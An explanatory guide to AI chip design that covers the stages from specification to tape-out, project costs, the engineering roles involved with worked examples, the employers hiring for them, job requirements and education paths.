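# Becoming an expert in AI hardware: jobs, skills and the shortage of experienced chip designers

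## What is an AI chip, and how is one designed?

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the calculations that train and run AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). One chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), and demand still exceeds supply. Designing a new one can take hundreds of engineers two or three years. They usually work for a different company from the one that manufactures the chip, and most handle only one part of the project, so careers in the field differ greatly depending on the stage of the process.

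### Why AI needs its own chips

Running an AI model is mostly multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Two 128-by-128 matrices contain about 33,000 numbers in total. Multiplying them by the schoolbook method takes 128 × 128 × 128 multiplications, about 2.1 million, because each number is used in 128 of them.

A general-purpose processor, or CPU, makes poor use of this. Because it can follow any program, it has to decode an instruction, fetch the numbers and store the result for every small step. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025), a talk by one of the TPU's architects, reports that adding two 8-bit numbers took 0.03 picojoules on an older manufacturing process, and that the control circuits and memory accesses around the arithmetic use most of the energy in a CPU.

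Google's solution was a grid of 256 by 256 simple units, called a systolic array. Each unit multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running total and passes the data to its neighbour without going back to memory. One fetch then serves more than 100 calculations, and the energy overhead per calculation falls more than tenfold. The idea dates from the 1970s, and computer architects had largely forgotten it by the time Google started on the first TPU in late 2013. Jouppi says that chip delivered over ten times as much performance per dollar of lifetime cost as its contemporaries, although it could only run models, not train them. Khan (2020), quoted in 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware*, put the advantage of AI chips over CPUs at "tens or even thousands of times", a range too wide to justify relying on any one number within it.

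An AI chip sits next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because its multipliers can work only as fast as numbers reach them. According to *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, Google's TPU v5e can do 197 trillion operations a second but can load only 810 billion bytes a second from its memory. If it performs fewer than about 240 operations for each byte it loads, the multipliers have to wait for data. The chapter also gives the example of a model with 200 billion parameters, at two bytes each, spread over 32 TPU v4 chips. Reading the parameters from memory takes about 10 milliseconds and has to be repeated for every step of text the model produces, so each step takes at least that long, however fast the arithmetic is.

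Chip designers therefore trade arithmetic against memory, and the right balance depends on the job. In April 2026 Google announced one TPU for training models and another for running them (Vahdat, *Our eighth generation TPUs*). The chip for running models has about a fifth less peak arithmetic than the training chip, but a third more high-bandwidth memory (288 gigabytes against 216) and a faster connection to it, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026).

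### Who does what

Until the mid-1980s the companies that designed chips also made them. Some rented spare factory capacity to smaller firms, but reluctantly, because they often preferred to own the designs they made. In 1987 Morris Chang, with the Taiwanese government and Philips, founded TSMC as a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. TSMC promised not to compete with its customers. *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership* (Palma, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2022), a report from Boston Consulting Group and the American industry's trade association, credits the foundry model with the rise of fabless companies, which design chips and pay a foundry to make them. Nvidia and AMD are fabless. TSMC took 70.2% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2025, according to Design & Reuse.

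Some companies that used to buy all their chips now design a few of their own. Google, Amazon and Tesla do this, and AI developers have followed. OpenAI has designed a chip called Jalapeño, and in 2026 Anthropic began hiring engineers to help design its own, according to a news story on Euronext.

Memory makers such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the HBM, which they mostly design and manufacture themselves. Packaging firms, and increasingly the foundries, join the memory and the processor into one unit. Packaging matters more than it used to because a lithography machine, which prints the circuit patterns, cannot expose an area larger than 26 by 33 millimetres, so anything bigger has to consist of several pieces of silicon, or dies. AMD's MI455X has 12 logic dies with a total of 320 billion transistors, according to Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) in *The EDA Primer*.

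Designers can't place 320 billion transistors by hand, so they depend on electronic design automation (EDA) tools, the software for designing and checking chips. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the market for these tools. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30% of the design code in most modern large chips is original in-house work, and the rest is reused from older designs or licensed from firms such as Arm.

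A single product can involve most of these parties. Google developed its eighth-generation training chip with Broadcom, while MediaTek reportedly led work on the other chip in that generation. According to heise online, TSMC apparently makes the computing dies.

### From specification to tape-out

Accounts of the design process divide it into different stages (Palma and colleagues count four, Wong and colleagues thirteen), but the order is much the same. Suppose a fabless company wants a chip for running large language models.

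Work on a chip begins with a specification, which sets a deadline and targets for speed, power, silicon area and cost. Performance in this market doubles every few years, so being a year late can end a project. The company also has to tell its suppliers early how many wafers and how much memory and packaging capacity it will want. The planners have to revise the targets before design starts if a feasibility study shows that they can't be met with the budget or engineers available.

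Architects then turn the targets into a block diagram. They decide how many multiplying grids the chip will have, how wide each grid should be, how much memory to put on the chip, and how fast the links between blocks must run. They also set an area limit for each block. These early simulations are crude but quick to run, and one might show that the planned memory can't supply the grids with data fast enough. The architects would then return to the specification, either to ask for more memory or to accept a slower chip.

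Next, engineers write the register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuit does in each clock cycle. It looks like software, but it describes hardware that all operates at once. Engineers already have to consider timing at this stage, because a signal takes time to pass through the logic between one storage element and the next. The slowest path limits the clock speed of the whole chip. If that path takes 0.2 nanoseconds, the clock cannot run faster than 5 gigahertz, and running it at that speed leaves no margin for manufacturing variation.

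Engineers start verifying the design, or testing it before manufacture, while they are still writing it. They run the RTL code in a simulator and compare its outputs with those of a reference model. They write only some of the tests by hand. For the rest, they define which inputs are legal, and a tool generates millions of random combinations within those rules, including odd cases that no one would have thought to try. For some properties, engineers can prove mathematically that the design behaves correctly for every possible input. However, wide arithmetic circuits, which are common in AI chips, exceed the capacity of these formal methods.

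Simulation is also slow. Wong and colleagues describe emulators, large arrays of reprogrammable chips that imitate the design at about 50 million cycles a second, roughly 1,000 times faster than software simulation. At those speeds, a trillion cycles takes under six hours on an emulator and nearly eight months in simulation. A finished chip running at 1 gigahertz runs that many in about 17 minutes, so even the long tests cover a short stretch of real use. Siemens (2026) announced that Nvidia had used Siemens emulation hardware to run trillions of cycles in days, before the first chip was made. Emulators also let programmers start writing the chip's software months before it exists.

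When the team finds a bug, the RTL designers revisit their code, and if the bug is bad enough, the architects revisit the block diagram. The team tracks which lines of code and which scenarios its tests have exercised. About 90% of the test cases finish quickly, but the rest can need weeks of specially written tests. When the team has met its coverage goals and no serious bugs remain open, it freezes the RTL code. Any later change needs formal approval and another round of checks.

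The next step is synthesis, in which a tool translates the RTL code into a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The tool chooses from tens of thousands of ready-made cells that the foundry or a licensed supplier provides. A second tool then proves that the gates and the code do the same thing, since synthesis can introduce errors.

Physical design turns that list into a layout. Engineers position the large blocks, plan the power supply, place millions of cells, distribute the clock signal and route the wires, through up to 19 layers of metal in a high-performance AI processor. On advanced chips, wires delay signals more than transistors do, so a design that met its timing before layout may miss it once the wires have real lengths. Engineers can fix small misses with a bigger gate or a shorter route, but large ones require changes to the RTL code. A last-minute RTL change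 undoes finished work and may add new bugs, and *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a paper from the chip-design start-up Verkor, calls it the most expensive and painful part of the whole process.

The layout must pass signoff before the company sends it to the foundry. Signoff checks the chip's timing and power, whether the layout matches the intended circuit, and whether it follows the foundry's geometric rules, whose manual can exceed 1,000 pages. Sending the file to the foundry is called tape-out because these files used to be sent on magnetic tape.

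A chip's layout is specific to one foundry's process. Moving a design to another foundry means replacing the library of cells it is built from, which forces rework through the rest of the tool flow. Tesla's AI5 chip taped out at Samsung in July 2026, months after its tape-out at TSMC (Shilov, 2026, *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*).

### The first chips come back

The foundry makes a set of masks, the stencils for printing each layer, and processes the wafers. Wong and colleagues estimate the wait for first silicon at 8 to 12 weeks in one passage and allow three to four months for fabrication in another. Paying for priority saves a few weeks. After packaging, engineers power up the chips on test boards and check their behaviour against the specification.

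Sometimes the chip doesn't start at all. More often it works with faults, and engineers can work around some of them in firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. If they can't, the company needs a respin, a second manufacturing run. A small fix may change only a few metal layers, but a large one requires repeating the design, verification and layout work and usually a full new set of masks, which costs tens of millions of dollars for an advanced process.

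Respins are normal. Harry Foster's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* reports on a Siemens EDA survey of 604 people on chip projects, 320 of them working on custom chips and the others on reprogrammable ones. Only 5% of the custom-chip group said their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, in Semiconductor Engineering, puts the historical rate at around 30% and the 2022 figure at 24%. Siemens changed how it recruited respondents in 2024, so the fall from 24% to 14% is less certain than the fall since. Even the 5% represents only about 16 people if all 320 answered the question. Siemens also sells verification tools, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Still, the downward trend is hard to dispute, and Wong and colleagues likewise report that first versions rarely go into production.

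The causes are less clear. An older survey in SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* ranked logic errors first, ahead of analogue, power and clocking faults, and traced many of them to specifications that were wrong or had changed. Logic errors remain a major cause in 2026, but respondents now also report firmware, safety and security problems. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips that fail when everything runs together under a real workload, even though each block is correct and the software starts up in emulation. Foster notes that the 2026 survey does not establish why the success rate fell.

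### What a project costs

Krishna and colleagues say a new leading-edge design costs well over $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months, with verification often accounting for over half the spending. They present these figures as common knowledge and give no source, and their company sells an AI agent that it promises will reduce them.

The most quoted estimates come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). In 2018 it estimated the cost of a design on the 5-nanometre process at $542.2 million. (The "nanometre" labels name manufacturing generations; smaller is newer.) Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* gives a more recent IBS figure of $725 million for a fairly large 2-nanometre chip, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification. Without software, the total is $411 million, close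 to the Verkor number. But verification is only 21% of the IBS total, or 37% without software. These are shares of cost, while Siemens EDA's "roughly half" is a share of project time and Wong and colleagues' "up to 70%" is a share of effort, which explains part of the disagreement.

The IBS estimates are probably too high. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* found that the firm's own estimate for a 16- or 14-nanometre chip fell from about $310 million in 2014 to $106 million in 2018. A similar reduction would bring the 5-nanometre figure down to around $280 million. Real projects also don't start from scratch, and the start-up Innovium raised $150 million for its first chip. Many AI chips repeat the same multiplying unit thousands of times, which makes them simpler than chips that combine many different functions. *What Will That Chip Cost?* nevertheless accepts the IBS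 figures as the right order of magnitude for leading-edge work, and industry sources in NDTV's *Anthropic Exploring Possibility Of Designing Its Own AI chips* put the cost of an advanced AI chip at roughly half a billion dollars. That seems a fair working figure for a large company's new flagship chip, including software, but a start-up's chip or a revision of an existing one can cost far less.

Development times may be shrinking. Roach (2026) reports in *'This is how AI should be used'* that OpenAI developed Jalapeño in half the typical time, with help from AI tools.

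### Design work and manufacturing work

A chip factory costs far more than a chip design. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* reported an IBS estimate of about $28 billion for a factory capable of 2-nanometre production, enough to pay for 38 designs at $725 million each. The work also differs. Designers write code, run tools and test finished chips, while manufacturing staff run and maintain the machines that take each wafer through thousands of processing steps.

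The foundry gives chip designers a process design kit, a package of files that describes how the transistors behave and which shapes the factory can print. Even the foundry's closest customers never see the manufacturing recipe behind the kit, such as the temperatures and etching chemistry. The division between design and manufacturing is less clear at the top of the industry, where Apple, Nvidia and AMD have departments that work with TSMC on custom cells, and integrated manufacturers employ both chip designers and process engineers.

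Workforce statistics often combine chip designers with factory workers. Palma and colleagues counted both when they wrote in 2022 that the semiconductor industry employed over a quarter of a million people in the United States. Wong and colleagues argue that there is a shortage of design engineers, citing the fact that a third of the American semiconductor workforce is over 55, but that figure also covers the whole industry, with no separate age figure for designers.

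## What jobs are there in AI chip design, and what does each involve?

In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, advertised for eight kinds of chip engineer in a single job listing (Anthropic, 2026). The jobs covered front-end design (mainly writing RTL code), verification, physical design, design for test, analogue circuits, foundry technology, design tools and packaging. A chip project also needs architects, security engineers and several kinds of programmer. The work ranges from designing individual transistors to jobs that rarely involve anything more detailed than a matrix multiplication.

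A small example shows how their work fits together. Suppose a company wants a chip with a grid of 128 by 128 multiply-add units, a quarter as many as in Google's 256-by-256 grid. Each unit does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 1.5 gigahertz. The most the grid can do is

128 × 128 × 2 × 1.5 billion ≈ 49 trillion operations a second.

The memory supplies 1 terabyte (a trillion bytes) a second, so the chip has to do about 49 operations on each byte it fetches, or the grid sits idle part of the time.

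### Architects

The architect must check whether the models that customers want to run reach 49 operations per byte. Multiplying two 128-by-128 matrices takes 4.2 million operations, about half of them multiplications and half additions. If each number takes one byte, the chip reads 32,768 bytes for the two matrices and writes 16,384 bytes of results. That is 85 operations per byte, so the grid stays busy. With two-byte numbers, which are more precise, the figure drops to 43, and the grid can work at most 87% of the time.

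Generating text for a single user is much worse, because at each step the chip rereads every parameter and uses it for just one multiplication and one addition. With one-byte parameters that is 2 operations per byte, so the chip manages 2 trillion operations a second, or 4% of its peak. Serving 25 users together would bring the figure up to 50, because each parameter the chip fetches would then serve all of them. (This ignores the data that the chip stores separately for each user, which also has to come from memory.)

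In response, the company could pay for faster memory, use smaller numbers, or put more memory on the chip itself. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes this last approach to the chip companies Cerebras and Groq. On-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon, however. The architect could also shrink the grid. A 64-by-64 grid peaks at only 12 trillion operations a second, but it would generate text for one user just as fast as the larger grid, because memory limits both. The right choice depends on how many users the company expects to serve at once, which the architect has to guess years ahead.

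An architect's daily work is mostly building performance models, which are programs that estimate how a proposed chip would run real workloads, and arguing about the results with other teams. NVIDIA's *Senior GPU Architect, Deep Learning* role starts at the earliest stage of defining a product, and the architect follows each new feature through modelling and validation until the silicon is ready. NVIDIA's *Deep Learning Computer Architect* role, for new graduates, requires fluent C++ and experience analysing language model performance. The architect gives the RTL designers a specification with the grid size, number format, clock speed, and limits on area and power.

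### RTL designers and verification engineers

An RTL designer could write the code for one multiply-add unit fairly quickly and then copy it 16,384 times to fill the grid. The circuits around the grid take more thought. At 1.5 gigahertz, data arriving at a terabyte a second comes to 667 bytes per clock cycle, and the designer has to build buffers that accept those bytes and pass them on in the right order. Each row of the grid needs its inputs one cycle later than the row before, so that each product is added to the right running total.

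The designer also decides how many bits each running total gets. An 8-bit signed number can range from −128 to 127, so the largest possible product is 16,384, and 128 of those add up to 2,097,152. A 22-bit signed total only goes up to 2,097,151, so the designer needs 23 bits, although dropping the extra bit would save 16,384 storage elements across the grid. Real chips usually keep even wider totals because they add up more than 128 products.

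If the designer uses 22 bits anyway, the error appears only when all 128 inputs and all 128 parameters in a column are −128. The total should then be a large positive number, but it comes out negative. There are 256 to the power of 256 possible combinations, a number with 617 digits, so purely random tests would almost certainly never find the one that fails. The verification engineer has to think of that case and write a test for it, or set the random generator to pick extreme values often.

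Timing faults are harder to foresee than arithmetic faults. The memory sometimes pauses, and the grid then has to hold its data and resume without losing or repeating a number. Engineers test this by inserting delays at random moments and by resetting the chip halfway through a calculation. They also check that the grid completes 32,768 operations per cycle when data is available, and they count a design that gives correct answers at half that rate as a failure.

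OpenAI's *Design Verification Engineer* starts by turning the specification into a test plan, then writes and runs the tests. Much of the work after that is finding out whether a failed test comes from a fault in the design, the test or the specification. Verification engineers send bug reports to the RTL designers and give the project's managers the evidence for freezing the code.

The RTL designer's work also has to meet other teams' needs. OpenAI's *RTL & Co-design Engineer (junior)* role includes building performance models and working with compiler teams as well as writing code. Designing the links between blocks is enough work for a specialist, so OpenAI advertises it separately as *Senior RTL Engineer, Interconnect Design*.

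### Physical designers

At 1.5 gigahertz, a clock cycle lasts 667 picoseconds. In that time, a signal has to get through the multiplier, the adder and the wires between them, with some margin left over. Suppose the signal takes 750 picoseconds in the first layout. If the physical designer can't shorten the delay enough with bigger gates and shorter routes, the RTL designer can split the calculation over two cycles, which requires more storage in all 16,384 units.

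The company could also accept a slower clock. At 750 picoseconds per cycle, the chip would run at 1.33 gigahertz and its peak would drop by 11%, to about 44 trillion operations a second. A single user generating text wouldn't notice, because memory would still limit the speed. The decision to spend another month on the layout is therefore partly the architect's, and a physical designer who understands the workload can save the team a lot of work.

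The design also has to stay within its power and wiring limits. The grid performs almost 25 trillion multiply-adds a second, so every 0.1 picojoule used per multiply-add adds about 2.5 watts. The 667 bytes arriving each cycle need more than 5,000 wires, if each wire carries one bit per cycle. That much wiring is a good reason to put the grid close to the memory interface, but other blocks may need that space too.

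OpenAI's *Physical Design Engineer* takes a block from its first floorplan to signoff. Much of the job is writing scripts that rerun the layout tools with different settings and compare the results. Physical designers also report back to the architects long before they send the finished layout to the foundry. One sample project Anthropic lists is making quick trial layouts of a critical block to give the architects measured speed, power and area.

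### Analogue and packaging engineers

Analogue designers work with a signal's actual voltage, whereas RTL designers treat the signal as either 0 or 1. The voltage matters most where data enters and leaves the chip. A common circuit there is the serdes (serialiser/deserialiser), which combines many slow signals into one very fast stream and separates them again at the other end.

NVIDIA's *Senior Mixed Signal Design Engineer* designs serdes circuits that run at 80 gigabits a second or more. At 80 gigabits a second, a link carries 10 gigabytes a second, or 53 bits in every cycle of the example chip's clock. Connecting two of the example chips at a terabyte a second would take 100 of these links in each direction. The engineer draws the circuits transistor by transistor and simulates the noise in them. The engineer also runs Monte Carlo simulations, which test the same circuit many times with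 random manufacturing variations, to check that the link will work on imperfect chips. Once the chip has been made, the engineer helps to measure and debug it.

The analogue designer delivers a finished block and a simplified model of it that the verification team can simulate. Not every company designs its own analogue blocks. Anthropic's sample projects include choosing a licensed link circuit and testing it on the first silicon, which still requires someone who can judge the circuit's quality.

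The packaging engineer gets those signals and the power supply to the chip. A stack of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, has 1,024 data connections, so at a terabyte a second each carries 7.8 billion bits a second. The connections run side by side, so a signal on one can disturb its neighbours. The engineer models them with electromagnetic simulators and changes their spacing, shielding and layout until errors are rare enough.

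Supplying power is difficult because AI chips use low voltages and very large currents. A 1,000-watt chip at 0.8 volts draws 1,250 amps, so a resistance of just 20 millionths of an ohm in the supply path lowers the voltage by 25 millivolts. Sudden changes in current are worse. If all 16,384 multiply-add units start at once, the voltage dips, the transistors slow down, and a path that only just met its 667-picosecond limit may fail. OpenAI's *ASIC Package SI/PI Engineer* has to analyse these dips as well as the signals (SI and PI stand for signal integrity and power integrity). The engineer agrees with the physical designers where on the chip each power and signal connection should go, and gives the package layout team rules to follow. This work starts at the feasibility stage because moving the memory interface later would disrupt everyone's work.

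### Test and security engineers

Test engineers check each chip that comes out of the factory, because a speck of dust can break a wire even when verification engineers have made sure the design is correct. Factory equipment can't reach the inside of a chip, so test engineers add test circuits while the RTL code is still being written, which is why employers call this work design for test. In test mode, these circuits join the chip's storage elements into long chains. The factory equipment feeds in a pattern of bits, runs the logic for a cycle, and compares the output with the expected result.

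Grids make the test engineer's job easier in one respect, because a spare column can replace a faulty one. If each multiply-add unit had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a defect, about 15% of the example grids would contain at least one bad unit. A spare column of 128 units would add less than 1% to the grid and make most of the faulty grids usable, provided that the tests can locate the fault and the chip can switch to the spare. The test engineer needs the architect to agree to the spare column early.

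Google has advertised for design-for-test engineers who define and build these circuits for its TPUs. In a similar role at OpenAI, the engineer also studies data on how chips age and fail in data centres, and works with other teams to adjust the chips' operating conditions. Test engineers mainly provide the factory with a set of test patterns and a rule for deciding which chips to throw away.

Security engineers may object to the same test circuits, because a chain that reads out every storage element could also read out a secret key. They must make sure test mode is locked once a chip leaves the factory, while still letting engineers investigate chips that customers return.

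Their main job is usually to design the root of trust, a small circuit that holds permanent code and keys. When the chip powers up, this circuit checks the firmware's digital signature before letting it run. It also records what it loaded and can sign that record so that a customer elsewhere can check it, which is called attestation. Without these checks, an attacker who replaced the firmware on the example chip might be able to copy a model's parameters out of its memory.

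NVIDIA's *Senior Security Architect* (2026) is a listing for someone to set the direction of security work across the company's processors. A start-up's listing for a *Principal Platform Security Architect* gives a commercial reason for such work: "Hyperscale customers will not deploy an accelerator they cannot verify". (These customers are the largest data-centre operators.) In OpenAI's *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, the job covers both the chip and the servers around it. The architect works with chip designers, verification engineers, firmware writers and the foundry, and produces security requirements for each of them. Some proposals for AI governance would also use attestation, in which a chip proves its identity and what software it is running.

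### The programmers who make the chip usable

The example chip needs software before it can do anything. Firmware engineers write the code that sets up the memory links at power-up and slows the clock if the chip gets too hot. OpenAI's list of openings includes a firmware engineer for modelling.

Kernel engineers write the small, heavily tuned programs that perform single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. They have to fit models of any size onto a 128-by-128 grid. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix divides exactly into 1,024 tiles, but one with 4,100 columns needs an extra strip of tiles in which only 4 of the 128 columns contain data.

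The work also involves timing. Data takes time to cross the grid, so a single 128-by-128 multiplication takes 382 cycles from the first input to the last result, even with one of the matrices already loaded. Each unit is busy for only 128 of those cycles. The kernel has to send the next multiplication in right behind the first, or the grid runs at about a third of its peak speed.

Compiler engineers write the software that translates a whole model into instructions for the chip and decides which data to keep close to the grid. This software can solve a problem left by the architect. With two-byte numbers, the example multiplication did only 43 operations per byte, too few to keep the grid busy. If the compiler arranges for the next step to use the results immediately, without sending them to memory, the figure rises to 64, and the grid can stay busy.

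The runtime is the software that launches kernels in the right order and allocates memory to each one. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, AI accelerator Runtime* develops it on a simulator before the chip exists, and reports awkward features of the design to the architects while there is still time to change them. These software jobs overlap. OpenAI's *Software Engineer* role on its Scaling team covers kernels, compilers and runtimes, while its *Software Engineer, Kernel Performance & AI Tooling* tunes kernels and builds AI systems that help with the tuning.

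Software engineers give the people who train and run models a working system, and their measurements also influence the design of the next chip. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, said in OpenAI (2026) that the company designed its Jalapeño chip around the kernels, memory movement and networking that matter most for its models.

### Who employs them

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips for sale and employ people in nearly all of these roles. AMD needs software engineers as well as circuit designers. A manager at its Colorado site told Area Development (*Semiconductor Demand Is Infinite. The Talent Isn't*, 2026) that the company increasingly wants chip designers who also understand AI software and advanced packaging.

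Broadcom sells networking chips and also turns other companies' designs into finished silicon. OpenAI designed the Jalapeño chip, Broadcom handled the silicon implementation and networking, and the manufacturer Celestica worked on boards and racks. Broadcom therefore presumably did much of the physical design. An engineer there may work on chips for several AI companies without choosing what those chips are for.

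The large cloud companies have their own chip design teams. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) lists Google, Amazon and Microsoft as designers of AI chips, and Liu's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* adds Meta. These companies are usually their own biggest customers, so a chip architect can ask the people who run the models what they need.

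Among the companies known mainly for developing AI models, OpenAI is the furthest along in designing its own chips. Axios reports that OpenAI expects to have a limited number of Jalapeño systems in place by the end of 2026, is well into developing a second chip and has begun planning a third. Jalapeño only runs models, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for training. OpenAI says Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, but Liu reports that the company brought in Broadcom in 2024, so the nine months probably leave out earlier planning.

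Anthropic is at a much earlier stage. It first publicly acknowledged that it was building a chip team in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*, and it will keep using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. By November the team had 15 people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering*. That is fewer than two people for each of the eight specialities in the August job listing, whereas hundreds usually work on a leading-edge chip. According to the listing, an engineer may write a specification, choose a supplier, review an outside firm's work and then help debug the first silicon. Someone who wants to spend ten years mastering one kind of circuit would probably be happier at Nvidia or Broadcom.

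Start-ups offer similar breadth with less funding. Some license designs instead of selling chips. Expedera, which licenses AI processor designs, had just under 70 staff when Semiconductor Engineering interviewed it for *Chip Companies Play Bigger Role In Shaping University Curricula*. Axiomise, a specialist in formal verification, hires about five graduates a year. EDA firms employ programmers to write design tools, and engineers who help customers use them. AI developers have also begun to hire people to build tools for chip design. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, AI for Chip Design* builds tools that let the company's models work on chip designs.

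Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and other Chinese companies also design AI chips. The jobs there are much the same as in the United States, but moving between the two countries' industries is difficult. OpenAI warns in its advertisements for chip jobs that candidates may have to meet legal-status requirements under American export control law.

### What the advertisements ask for

The requirements below come from American job advertisements. Most of OpenAI's advertisements are undated, but several mention Jalapeño, which the company announced in June 2026. The second verification job is Google's *ASIC Design Verification Engineer, TPU Cloud Compute* (2026).

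| Role | Employer | Degree and experience | Languages and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architect, new graduate | NVIDIA | Master's or PhD; 2+ years of relevant experience | C++, GPU computing |
| RTL designer, junior | OpenAI | Graduate research or industry experience | Verilog or SystemVerilog |
| Verification engineer | OpenAI | Bachelor's or master's, plus 3 years | SystemVerilog, UVM, VCS, Questa, Verdi |
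| Verification engineer, TPU | Google | Bachelor's plus 4 years | SystemVerilog or Verilog |
| Physical designer | OpenAI | Bachelor's plus 4 years, master's plus 2, or PhD plus 0–1 | Python, Bazel, Tcl |
| Analogue designer, senior | NVIDIA | Master's plus 5 years | Cadence Virtuoso, Spectre, HSpice |
| Packaging engineer | OpenAI | 5 years | HSPICE, Ansys and Cadence simulators |
| Test and reliability engineer | OpenAI | Bachelor's plus 15 years, master's plus 10, or PhD plus 3 | RTL design, design for test |
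| Security architect | OpenAI | 10 years | Rust or C/C++, Python |
| Runtime engineer | OpenAI | No minimum stated | C, C++ or Rust; chip simulators |

SystemVerilog comes closest to being a shared language, since RTL designers use it to describe circuits and verification engineers use it to test them. UVM is a standard way of organising those tests, and VCS, Questa and Verdi are commercial programs for running and debugging them. Physical designers mostly need Python and Tcl, the scripting language used to control many layout tools. Analogue designers use different tools, so changing speciality means learning new software as well as new theory.

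A PhD can replace three or four years of experience for a physical designer applying to OpenAI, and twelve for a reliability engineer. A formal degree is often not required, though. Google and Nvidia accept equivalent practical experience for the verification and analogue jobs, and Anthropic will consider training or experience in place of a bachelor's degree.

Anthropic requires a direct personal contribution to a chip that taped out and shipped, as well as practical experience with AI coding tools. Even the junior listings clearly aren't for beginners. OpenAI's junior RTL advertisement mentions a record of taking complex blocks to tape-out, and a job board's summary of Nvidia's new-graduate role includes two years of experience.

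These companies are a poor guide to the whole field, because several are building small teams quickly and have little time to train anyone. Semiconductor Engineering's survey of EDA and design firms found that a bachelor's degree is often sufficient, a master's is common, and employers generally want a PhD only for advanced research. The firms recruit from physics and mathematics as well as electrical engineering and computer science. Cadence hires about 300 people a year through the routes in that survey, half with a bachelor's degree and half with a master's or a PhD.

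## How do people become chip designers, and how long does it take?

Most chip designers start with a degree in electrical or computer engineering, often followed by a master's. They then need about a year in their first job to become fully useful. By a rough calculation, it takes ten to fifteen years from starting university to see three chips through from specification to tape-out. Others enter with a PhD, or move from software, another kind of engineering, or a different job at a chip company. In the United States, foreign students also need a visa, and many won't get one.

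### A degree, and often a master's

In 2022, 86% of jobs at fabless companies required at least a four-year degree, and nearly half required an advanced one, according to a company survey in the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023). Only two-thirds of those jobs were in engineering, computing or mathematics, so the share of design jobs that require an advanced degree is probably higher.

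Electrical engineering courses concentrate on circuits, signals and electromagnetism, which suits future analogue and packaging engineers. Computer engineering courses spend more time on digital logic, processors and programming. Students on either course normally write some RTL code, perhaps for a small processor. A master's adds the subjects closest to the job, such as physical design, verification and advanced computer architecture. Siemens EDA likes candidates to have a bachelor's degree in either hardware or software and a master's in the other, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

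A bachelor's degree takes four years in the United States, and a master's takes one or two more. Tuition ranges from about $12,000 a year for a local student at a typical public university to over $60,000 at the most expensive private ones, so six years could cost from $72,000 to $360,000 before living costs and scholarships. PhD students can often cover their costs by working as research assistants, but MIT's *Education and workforce development* notes that this is hard to do during a stand-alone master's with a thesis. The pay afterwards is good. Engineering, computing and mathematical staff at fabless companies earned $173,000 on average in the Bureau of Industry and Security survey, compared with $103,670 for those occupations nationally, though new graduates earn less than the average.

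Not everyone may need the master's. 80,000 Hours treats it as optional, but Robert Boissy, a reader commenting on Semiconductor Engineering's *Can A Computer Science Student Be Taught To Design Hardware?*, says that most American companies now require a graduate degree for entry-level jobs. For its advertised physical design job, OpenAI accepts a master's in place of two years of experience. A two-year master's therefore saves no time in qualifying for that job, although it may well help someone get a first job and start gaining experience.

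Internships matter at least as much as the choice of degree. Nvidia calls them its main source of new graduates, and 73% of the entry-level staff at onsemi, a chip manufacturer, had been interns there, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Apprenticeships are rare at companies that design chips but don't manufacture them. Boissy argues that capable students at lesser-known Midwestern universities have poor prospects because few nearby technology companies offer internships and many have moved their junior jobs overseas. He gives no data, but the hiring figures make it plausible that a lack of internships hurts these students' prospects.

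### The first year in the job

New graduates still have a lot to learn about a company's tools and designs. The general estimate in the Bureau of Industry and Security survey is nine to twelve months or more of extra training for engineers and for workers at fabless companies. Karsten and Koslosky (2026), in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, write that engineers new to the industry typically need one to two years. They cite the same survey, but that figure comes from a single company that both designs and manufactures chips. Their report also covers only manufacturing, so the survey's general estimate is the better one for chip designers.

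The employer pays for that year. Suppose a new engineer earns $120,000 and takes up one day a week of a mentor who earns $200,000. The company spends $160,000 on salaries before it has a fully productive engineer, who may then leave. For this reason, many companies have no training programme and avoid applicants with little experience.

Companies that train people mostly take about a year to do it. Semiconductor Engineering describes a one-year programme at Cadence that teaches chip design to interns and new graduates through online courses and supervised work. Siemens EDA says its twelve-month programme brings graduates almost to the level of someone with three years' experience. However, that programme prepares them for technical sales and makes them experts in a narrow part of the company's products. A chip designer would need to know much more about how one block affects another.

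### A PhD

An American PhD usually takes five or six years after a bachelor's degree. The student spends most of that time on one problem, such as a new way to organise memory or a more efficient link between chips, and may design and test a real chip to show that the idea works. The degree is good preparation for architecture, analogue design and research.

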